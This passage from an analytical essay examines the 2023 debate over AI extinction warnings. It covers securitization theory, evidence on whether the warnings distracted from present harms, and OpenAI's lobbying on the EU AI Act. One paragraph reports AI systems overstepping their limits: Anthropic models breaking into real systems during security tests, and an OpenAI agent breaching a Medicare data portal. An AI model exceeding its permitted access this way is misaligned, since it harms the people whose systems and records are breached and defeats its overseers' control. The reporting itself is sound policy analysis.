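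Floyd also sorts functional actors by what they do. Epistemic communities object on the basis of expert knowledge, which describes Gebru, Bender and their colleagues. Gatekeepers control what the public gets to hear, and Floyd includes both the news media and academic journals among them, so *Nature*, which is both, qualifies. Strictly speaking, though, functional actors get involved only once a securitization is under way. Floyd calls people who try to head one off beforehand "pre-emptors". That is probably her most exact term for the critics, since no government had taken emergency measures against AI extinction in the spring of 2023.

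Floyd does not think that even a genuine audience can veto a securitization. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, many people in the affected parts of West Africa opposed the emergency measures meant to protect them, and some attacked the workers who were burying the dead, but the measures continued. She allows that mass protest can sometimes stop a securitization in a democracy, but critics in 2023 made the distraction argument in open letters, articles and conference speeches.

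Most of the critics are best described as rival experts. They were trying to convince the same governments as the signatories, and one group explicitly addressed its letter to news media and policymakers. That group was also a competing speaker in the full sense, because it made its own claim about who faced an existential threat. The critics were an audience only in Balzacq's moral sense, as one of many groups whose agreement would have helped.

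Governments were the audience that mattered most, but by Nathan Sears's account some mattered more than others. *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial page, reproduces the abstract of a paper in which he defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity. He compared eight countries on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only China, Russia and the United States met the definition. If an adequate response to a threat to all humanity depends on those three agreeing, then the signatories achieved less than it seemed by winning over Britain or the European Commission, and the same is true of any success the critics had there.

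### Five things to refuse

The critics did withhold acceptance, but of different things. Salter observes, according to E-International Relations, that an audience may reject the threat itself or challenge the proposed response. Those two categories are too broad for the texts of 2023, because a critic can deny that the threat exists, dispute how it ranks among other problems, distrust the speaker, oppose the remedy, or object to the choice of what to protect.

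In answering the pause letter, Gebru rejected the threat, the speakers and the referent object, but she accepted several of the remedies and wanted the law to go further. She demanded binding rules on the ground that the ordinary harms were bad enough to justify them. This combination is hard to explain with securitization theory, under which people who reject the threat should oppose special measures and leave the issue to ordinary politics, where it may well lead to no action.

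Lazar's case is almost the reverse. He had signed the pause letter, so he had already accepted one version of the warning, and he objected mainly to the urgency of the May statement. When he and his colleagues challenged the company heads to shut their data centres, they took for granted the logic of securitization, that an imminent threat to everyone would justify drastic action. They therefore rejected the extinction warning only partly, by disputing the priority it was given.

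Counting both Lazar and Gebru as critics who said no hides a difference that officials would have had to act on. A government persuaded by Lazar would keep extinction on its list of concerns but address other problems first, while one persuaded by Gebru would drop extinction from the list and regulate AI companies at least as strictly.

Distrust of the people giving the warnings has since developed into a more technical argument about risk thresholds, the levels of danger a society will tolerate from a technology. Risk analysts settled these thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, but nobody has agreed on them for AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with their own thresholds, distorted by talk of an arms race and speculative existential risk. They want the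 public to decide how much harm to human life is acceptable. Because their objection is about who decides what counts as safe enough, one could agree with all of it and still think extinction a serious possibility.

Critics can also decline to accept that a threat is real without denying it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, such as that machines will become conscious and turn against people. They hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are, and they would rather study how AI is built into society now. Their conclusions are limited because they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, though they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. It is fair to criticize weak journal articles, but the better arguments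 may have been published elsewhere.

### Who speaks for humanity

The objection to the referent object also came from within existential risk research. Tom Hobson worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when he and Olaf Corry published their reply to Sears in September 2023. Sears had proposed "existential security", a policy framework centred on human survival. Hobson and Corry argued that anyone who declares that humanity needs protecting is also deciding what humanity is and what may be done in its name.

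Their fear that a powerful few would make that decision has some basis in history. In the past, people who spoke for humanity or civilization classed others as savages, closer to nature than to mankind, and justified wars as a defence of human life. They saw a more recent warning in Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which concerns technologies that might let a few people destroy civilization. They read it as showing that an uncritical appeal to security can lead to surveillance of the whole planet and policing of people before they have done anything.

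Hobson and Corry also warned against treating risks as if they were threats. Emergency powers suit a threat, because the emergency ends when the threat does. If governments applied those powers to risks, which never quite go away, the emergency could become permanent and spread into everything. This is a reason to be glad that the May signatories named no exceptional measure, although they probably didn't have this reason in mind.

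None of this is evidence against the danger itself. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people whom talk of humanity has left out, so they have as much reason as anyone to want it prevented. The question about representation also applies to the critics, since the signatories of the Free Press letter spoke for refugees and religious minorities who had not chosen them either. They could answer that several of them worked with such groups, which most of the May signatories could not claim, but that is a difference of degree. Hobson and Corry left open whether existential security would bring necessary collective action or weaken normal politics. They also asked whether national security is really obsolete in the face of such dangers or whether we only wish it were.

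### Embrace, hedge and refuse

Because governments were the audience that mattered, their answers need to be sorted by a fixed standard. The evidence is what ministers, heads of government or official bodies say on the government's behalf about AI policy in general. A government's category depends on whether it accepts that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future and, if it does, how it ranks that danger.

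| Response | The danger to humanity | Its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Embrace | Officials present it as a serious possibility | They call preventing it a priority and put no other harm level with it or above it |
| Hedge | Officials present it as a serious possibility | They put other harms, such as discrimination or the loss of a national lead, beside it or above it |
| Refuse | Officials dismiss it, or leave it out of a general statement on AI | None |

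Praise for AI's benefits does not affect a government's category, since nearly every government offers some. Silence about extinction counts as refusal only where one would expect the subject to come up, as in a national strategy or a leader's main speech on AI. Its absence from a document on how hospitals should buy software is not evidence of refusal. A joint declaration is weaker evidence than a government's own text, because diplomats negotiate the wording and a state may sign for the sake of other passages. Each judgement applies only to a particular office at a particular date, because a prime minister may accept the extinction warnings while a regulator in the same country ignores them, and a new government may reverse both positions.

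A government that talks about AI "safety", or even "catastrophic risk", has not necessarily accepted the extinction warning. To accept it, officials have to name the danger and say that it threatens humanity. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* maps the words most closely associated with "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest was "health" in the European Union's texts, "robustness" in American texts and "stability" in Chinese texts. Officials from all three could therefore promise safe AI and mean, respectively, a certified product, reliable software and an orderly society. The comparison is slightly uneven because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, but it is good enough to show that the word "safety" alone doesn't settle what officials accepted.

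What governments did should be recorded separately from what they said, because a government can accept the frame in a speech and then do nothing, or reject it and still impose strict rules. Roe separated identification from mobilization for the same reason. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that making developers report how they train and test powerful models requires no securitization, since drug and aviation regulators routinely ask for similar things. They think securitization probably would be required for a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability. A reporting rule is therefore weak evidence that a government believes in the danger, and a system of that kind would be much stronger evidence.

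### Four tests of influence

Four tests help show whether a government that hedged or refused in 2023 was influenced by the critics or had its own reasons.

For the critique to have influenced a government, the government's position has to have changed after the critique reached it. This test can rule out influence more easily than prove it. Lazar and his colleagues published their answer on the same day as the May statement, so most officials would have met the warning and the objections at about the same time. The critique was also older than the warnings. "Stochastic Parrots" appeared in 2021, and an official who had accepted its argument then would show no change in 2023.

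Contact between the critics and a government may be documented in evidence given to a committee, a citation in an official paper, a seat on an advisory body or a list of people at a meeting. These records show that critics had access, but not that they persuaded anyone, and a government may invite critics just so it can say it did. A missing record does not prove that officials were unaware of the criticism, because they could have read about it in newspapers.

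Shared wording can be evidence that a government heard the critics, but phrases such as "real harms" and "bias" are too common to trace to anyone. A distinctive argument is better evidence, particularly the argument that a threat can be existential for one person and not only for the species. US Vice President Kamala Harris made that argument in a speech in November 2023, so her speech is the obvious text to examine. The borrowing is even clearer for the May statement. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its words about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. Borrowed words show that a speechwriter had read the original, but not that anyone changed a policy because of it.

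The most important test of the critics' influence should be what the government already believed. If a ministry was drafting rules against discriminatory software before March 2023, the critics aren't needed to explain its concern for present harms in November. They may still have supplied language or made it easier to resist pressure to change course, but they would have been reinforcing a position the ministry already held. The case for influence is much stronger if a government had shown little interest in such harms, met the critics, and then began to argue as they did. Even then, lobbying by companies or fear of a foreign rival might explain the change, and both were common in 2023.

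A government that passes all four tests probably acted because of the critics. One that passes on timing, contact and wording but already held the view probably just welcomed their support. Timing alone is very weak evidence. The same tests should apply to the signatories' influence, since a prime minister who warned of extinction in June 2023 may have worried about it long before May.

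## Whether extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms

Critics claimed that present harms received less attention because prominent people warned about extinction. In 2023 they mostly asserted this without evidence, as did people who replied that there was room for both worries. Researchers have since produced some evidence, but the best of it concerns the part of the critics' claim that was least plausible to begin with.

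### Share, amount and cause

"Less attention" can mean a smaller share or a smaller amount, and the two can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the dangers of AI get 100 units of attention before the warnings, 80 of them for present harms. A year later the total is 160 units, and present harms get 96. Their share has dropped from 80% to 60%, while the amount has grown by a fifth. A critic who measures share and an opponent who measures amount would both be right about whether present harms lost attention, though they would give opposite answers.

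Neither figure measures the effect of the warnings, because the same before-and-after numbers are consistent with either a loss or a gain for present harms. If ChatGPT would have raised total attention to 160 units anyway, with present harms keeping their 80% share, present harms would have received 128 units, so the warnings reduced their attention by 32 units. If the total would have stayed at 100 without the warnings, the warnings increased attention to present harms by 16 units.

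Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, described two models. In the first, AI ethics and AI safety compete for a fixed amount of attention, so whatever one gains the other loses. In the second, attention to safety makes people take AI's consequences in general more seriously, and some of the new interest goes to ethics. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose own work is mostly on the safety side, thought that only evidence could decide between them. The argument by Richards and colleagues that legislatures, academics and funders have to choose depends on something like the first model. It also assumes that the time a legislature spends on rogue AI would otherwise go to biased AI rather than to unrelated subjects.

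Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another probably depends on the kind of attention. A person can start to worry about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes. Newspapers have limited space, though, and a research grant or a week of committee time spent on one risk cannot be spent on another. The critique is therefore most plausible for money and lawmaking and least plausible for public concern, which researchers have measured best.

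### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

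Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across subjects.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce a few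 striking results by chance. The adjusted P-values below allow for this. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the value is under 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
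| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, the figures for those risks should be negative, but only one is. That exception is hard to dismiss because it is the largest effect in the table and narrowly missed significance. However, the third experiment, which was larger and had every participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found no similar effect. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even when they had just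 read about existential risks.

The article's title is firmer than its results. Hoes and Gilardi also state flatly in their discussion that reading about existential risks does not reduce concern about immediate harms, but when reporting the numbers they conclude only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* was less careful and concluded from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

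Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms. They tested the distraction hypothesis on rating scales, where a participant can give every risk nine out of ten, so the results don't show which risks people would put first. Some participants also ranked the risks, but the test didn't use those rankings. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many.

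The bigger limitation of the Zurich study is that it tested individual readers, not governments. Reading headlines for a few minutes cannot reproduce the experience of officials who hear one warning repeatedly for months from people they respect and then have to decide which bill to draft first. A voter's concern about biased software might stay at eight out of ten while the bill on biased software is delayed by two years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, makes the same distinction. It counts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happened to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

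An earlier and much smaller experiment by Friedrich supports the same conclusion as the Zurich one. According to *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, Friedrich asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those who thought about safety first were no less concerned about bias and more supportive of policies against it. BlueDot's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* notes that the respondents were students, and with a sample of 82 the result is only suggestive.

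*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find which messages about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, the study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It finished last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

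This method only ranks messages, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organizations and believe that AI poses an extinction risk. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they think public pressure on those issues would lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

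If extinction is the theme that moves Americans least, it can hardly have displaced their concerns about jobs and children. But Trippenbach and colleagues also observe that when the public ranks an issue low, as it does AI, elites and institutions mostly settle the policy. This helps the critics, because they were worried about elites and institutions, and a poll of the public is little evidence of what those groups think.

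### News coverage

Reporters wrote far more about ordinary harms than about extinction, at least in English. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles about AI published by national news outlets between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to identify the negative effects each one mentioned. The final sample had 16,312 articles from 27 countries, and an article could count in several categories.

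| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including sexual images and abuse | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as mentioned existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

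These figures are rough. GPT-4o put about 15% of a hand-checked sample into plainly wrong categories, and Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because of paywalls and dead links. Some of the "societal" harms, such as mass unemployment, were forecasts when journalists wrote about them. The study's main limitation on the distraction question is that it pools nearly three years of coverage. Existential risk had a small share over the whole period, but the study can't show whether present harms lost share in May and June 2023, when the extinction warning was front-page news.

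Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) do follow the change over time in *Setting the AI Agenda*. They searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three readers classified the main argument as concerning a short-term risk in 31 pieces, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32. Articles about each kind of risk became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT, but those about short-term risk increased much more. None of the 24 pieces by politicians and campaign groups argued about long-term risk.

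Bruinsma and colleagues wrote in their introduction that much media attention had turned to long-term risks since the pause letter, but their count for Sweden doesn't support this. One of them, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles in the sample, so a colleague coded those. The later one, from February 2023, has a title that translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so the distraction critique was in the Swedish press a month before the pause letter. A sample of 74 articles from one country is too limited for the exact proportions to be reliable, but the amount of writing about present harms clearly increased.

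### Money and lawmaking

Erich Grunewald assembled what is still the widest collection of indicators in December 2023, and Häggström and others have relied on it. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side, looked at web searches, social media followers, grants and new policies. Each of these indicators is weak, as Grunewald said.

Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright all increased after the spring of 2023, but a simple before-and-after comparison proves little about the effect of extinction warnings. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk had itself affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It was positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased software, negative for copyright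 (about −0.3 standard deviations), and very slightly negative for "AI ethics". If these estimates are right, people searched for copyright more than before but less than they would have without the extinction warnings. Grunewald did not think the estimates were reliable, because other influences on searches could easily distort them.

Leading critics gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during the wave of warnings as before it, and Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan each had a sudden jump. But they were prominent that spring partly because they were attacking the warnings, so their new followers may have been more interested in that dispute than in present harms.

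Grants are better evidence, because money is easier to count and harder to share between causes. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group to date. That November ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on work focused on present harms. Funders decide slowly, so some of these grants must have been in preparation before anyone signed the warnings. Some of the money may also have come because critics complained, in which case they helped prevent the diversion they predicted. Even so, the organizations most likely to lose funding were getting more money that year.

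In April 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended about $4 million for the Center for AI Safety alone, nearly four times what Ford gave Gebru's institute in August. That is a large imbalance, but the grant diverted money from work on present harms only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded that work.

As evidence that policymakers were still addressing present harms, Grunewald cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and bills in Congress on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. But Grunewald accepted the British government's AI summit that November as some evidence that other concerns had been crowded out, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with matters related to existential risk.

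American state legislators have shown even less sign of being distracted from present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks that state legislative committees raised in their reports on AI with those in research on how people use computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports, and people's excessive reliance on AI in 27%. None of the reports discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones, which came up in 48% of the research papers. Counting mentions is a crude measure of attention, however, and state committees have no say over international summits.

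### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to state the distraction argument formally and checked it step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They drew on the *Nature* editorial, Gebru and Kaltheuner's remarks at RightsCon, and a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
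2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of present AI.
3. So it distracts from the real harms of present AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues asked of each effect whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had excited investors and frightened researchers at the same time. They doubted that the warnings had caused either of the two effects that concern companies. Their main example of a politician was Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

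They also rejected the second premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They conceded that there could be "some" distraction. For instance, companies might describe the future so abstractly that they played down present harm, and people worried about bias might want developers to clean up training data while people worried about extinction thought this useless. Overall, they judged the argument "largely unsupported".

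Risto Uuk, the second author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. His affiliation doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is relevant, particularly because the paper is offered as an outside assessment of the institute's critics. Swoboda and colleagues took much of their evidence about attention from Grunewald, so the two are not separate findings.

Their reconstruction makes the argument harder to defend than necessary, though they said openly that they were not attributing the premises to anyone. Critics could drop most of the first premise without weakening the argument, because that premise requires four effects to be real when one would be enough. Richards and colleagues needed none of the four, only the observation that institutions can't do everything at once. The Californian example is also less reassuring than it looks, because the legislature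 had already spent time passing the bill on catastrophic risks when Newsom vetoed it.

The critics' best answer would be to drop the claim about totals and argue that a few decisions, such as who speaks at the first international AI summit and what the first major AI law is designed to prevent, matter far more than the average news article. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for a version of this argument, in which influential plans for governing AI leave a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

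Policies to address extinction and present harms can also conflict, even if the two issues don't compete for attention. A reader who commented on *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* gave two examples. People worried about extinction have often wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, so that fewer of them race, but this concentrates power in the way critics of present harms most dislike. A government that believed in the danger might also restrict civil liberties more than would be acceptable if the danger were small. Evidence about headlines, searches and grants doesn't answer this objection. But the objection is to particular policies, and someone who accepted it could still want governments to take extinction seriously.

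### Whether certain harms should come first

If the warnings did take some attention from present harms, that would be a mistake only if present harms deserved it more. Many critics argued that they did, because present harms are certain. Richards and colleagues wrote that the foremost concern should be massive suffering of a kind "we know is possible" with existing or imminent technology. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender wanted legislators to base policy on sound research, which they thought excluded work such as a Microsoft paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

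Huw Price and Matthew Connelly replied, in a letter that *Nature* published in October 2023, that a danger can be uncertain and still too large to set aside (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). Price then developed the argument alone, using the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as his main example. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, but engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100.

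Price concluded from this that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. An emergency department treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price argued that when the possible mistake is ignoring a threat to everyone, the people who want to dismiss the threat have to meet a far higher standard of proof than the people who raise it.

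In the published version of *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) added an answer to the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, which is much like the objection Richards and colleagues had raised. Price granted that it has force when probabilities are tiny, but noted that the probabilities people were giving for AI were not. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues complained that such figures are only polled opinion, but this one would have to be too high by a very wide margin for the danger to be negligible.

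Under the principle, governments shouldn't ignore the danger, but whether they should rank it above wrongful arrests is a separate judgement that depends on how likely the danger is and what anyone can do about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, states that if the leading arguments that AI threatens human existence are weaker than they seem, it becomes relatively more attractive to work on more immediate harms from AI and on problems such as poverty and global health. Critics who argued that extinction was improbable therefore made a more useful argument than those who argued only that it was a distraction. Price thought it was a mistake to choose between near and distant risks, and wanted the same community to work on both.

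Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped draft the May statement and collect signatures for it, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, that present harms and extinction risk have some of the same causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan gave the example of healthcare software meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. Its designers used past spending as a measure of need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the software passed them over. The other cause is pressure to release systems quickly, with little accountability if they fail.

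Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. Gebru and her colleagues could have accepted most of these proposals. The health example supports the argument well because it involved a system pursuing a badly chosen measure of success, which many safety researchers fear on a larger scale. Their other main example fits less well. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud using automated risk profiles, but it had no competitors to race against. Brauner and Chan admitted that work on the two kinds of harm sometimes differs.

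Häggström expected both camps to accuse each other of stealing attention, but found that the calls to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. On the safety side, Hinton ranked extinction above bias but said that people urgently needed to confront bias. The imbalance is probably real, but the explanation is less flattering than Häggström's. Safety researchers already had the attention of presidents and prime ministers in 2023, so they had less reason to complain about attention going to others.

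Häggström thought the conflict came down to whether the risk is real. The case that it is real depends on three claims: machines can far exceed people in the abilities that matter for taking control, this could happen fairly soon, and such machines might have goals unlike ours unless someone prevents it. Critics who have good arguments against any of these claims should give them, and Häggström thought they rarely did. Häggström also speculated about their motives, suggesting for example that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. This speculation is much weaker, since one could as easily say that people who expect to escape discrimination find extinction the more gripping danger.

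Häggström saw the two camps as natural allies against a third, the accelerationists, who think caution about AI is the main threat. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later sorted the ways the camps deal with each other into confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and the approach they recommend, "critical bridging", where the camps work on problems they share.

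### What was still speculative in 2026

The word "speculative" covers both distant dangers and dangers that nobody has seen any sign of. Häggström already thought in 2024 that "long-term" was misleading, because many estimates of the time until the critical advance had shrunk from decades to single-digit years. By late 2026 AI was also speeding up its own development, one of the routes to danger that Häggström had described. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

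Experts' concerns do not divide neatly between present and speculative harms either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who each chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Centralized power, disinformation, a loss of shared reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems followed within about five percentage points, so the leading concerns included both present and speculative harms.

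AI systems have overstepped their instructions and done damage outside the laboratory, though nobody has observed one trying to end humanity, and several steps in the argument that one might are still conjecture. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after discounting evidence that the targets were real. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. In 2023 the critics would have counted a breach of health records by an agent acting outside its limits as a present harm, and the signatories would have seen it as an early sign of lost control.

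## Whether extinction warnings served companies and excluded others

A warning can be accurate even if the people who give it profit from it. Many of the 2023 critics argued that talk of extinction suited the companies building AI, but they meant different things by this.

The harshest claim is that company heads issued the warnings without believing them. Evidence for this would be private statements that contradict the public ones, or conduct that makes no sense for someone who fears extinction. A milder claim is that the companies benefited from the warnings, whatever their executives believed. Critics who make this claim have to show a gain, such as new investment or a weaker law, and give some reason to think the warnings caused it. Other critics claimed that the warnings let a small, well-funded group set the agenda. That could be true even if everyone in the group was sincere and made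 no money, so the relevant evidence is who paid whom, who had access to officials, and what those officials then did differently.

### Bad faith

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had a large stake in AI when they signed the May statement, but this does not show that they doubted the warning. Many other signatories had no stake in an AI company, and Hinton had just given up a job at Google, so it is hard to believe that the companies invented the fear. The executives could still have had their own reasons for joining a sincere warning.

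Their conduct is better evidence, and it is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a worried person might run an AI company because a leading company can draw others towards safer practices, which recruits and customers reward. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The argument is coherent, but an executive who cared only about money would do much the same. A sacrifice would be more informative, and Anthropic has made a small one. It recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column by VandeHei and Allen (2026).

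In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but does not say the same of Altman or Musk. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The claim of bad faith is the least supported of the three, at least against Amodei. The documents that count most against Altman's company are about regulation and do not show what he believed about extinction.

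### Rules for future systems

Sarah Myers West complained that industry figures were pushing accountability into the future. Her complaint describes a process in which an executive warns about a system nobody has built, lawmakers respond with rules for such systems, and the company gets credit for asking for regulation while the products it already sells escape it. Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023 roughly fits, since he asked for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems.

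A month later, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described records that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The records concerned the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which was then a draft. The draft placed its strictest requirements, including human oversight, on systems classed as "high risk".

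Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that the EU's draft AI Act would classify general-purpose systems as high risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper to argue that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not in itself high risk. OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

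The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for TIME. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

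This was embarrassing for Altman, who had spent the previous month touring capitals and calling for global regulation. In London he had also said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he later took that back. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, noted that OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but resisted proposals to make them a legal minimum.

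But the records do not show OpenAI using extinction to escape regulation. It sent the white paper six months before the pause letter and eight months before the May statement. By Perrigo's account, the company argued that its existing safeguards were good enough, and Chander thought it had used the public benefits of AI to hide its financial interest. Neither argument depends on a threat to humanity. Microsoft and Google lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI would probably have resisted the high-risk label even if nobody had mentioned extinction. A company can also fear a future superintelligence and think GPT-3 fairly harmless without contradicting itself. The TIME report is good evidence that OpenAI wanted less regulation than it called for in public, but not that the warnings helped the company get its way.

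### Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford

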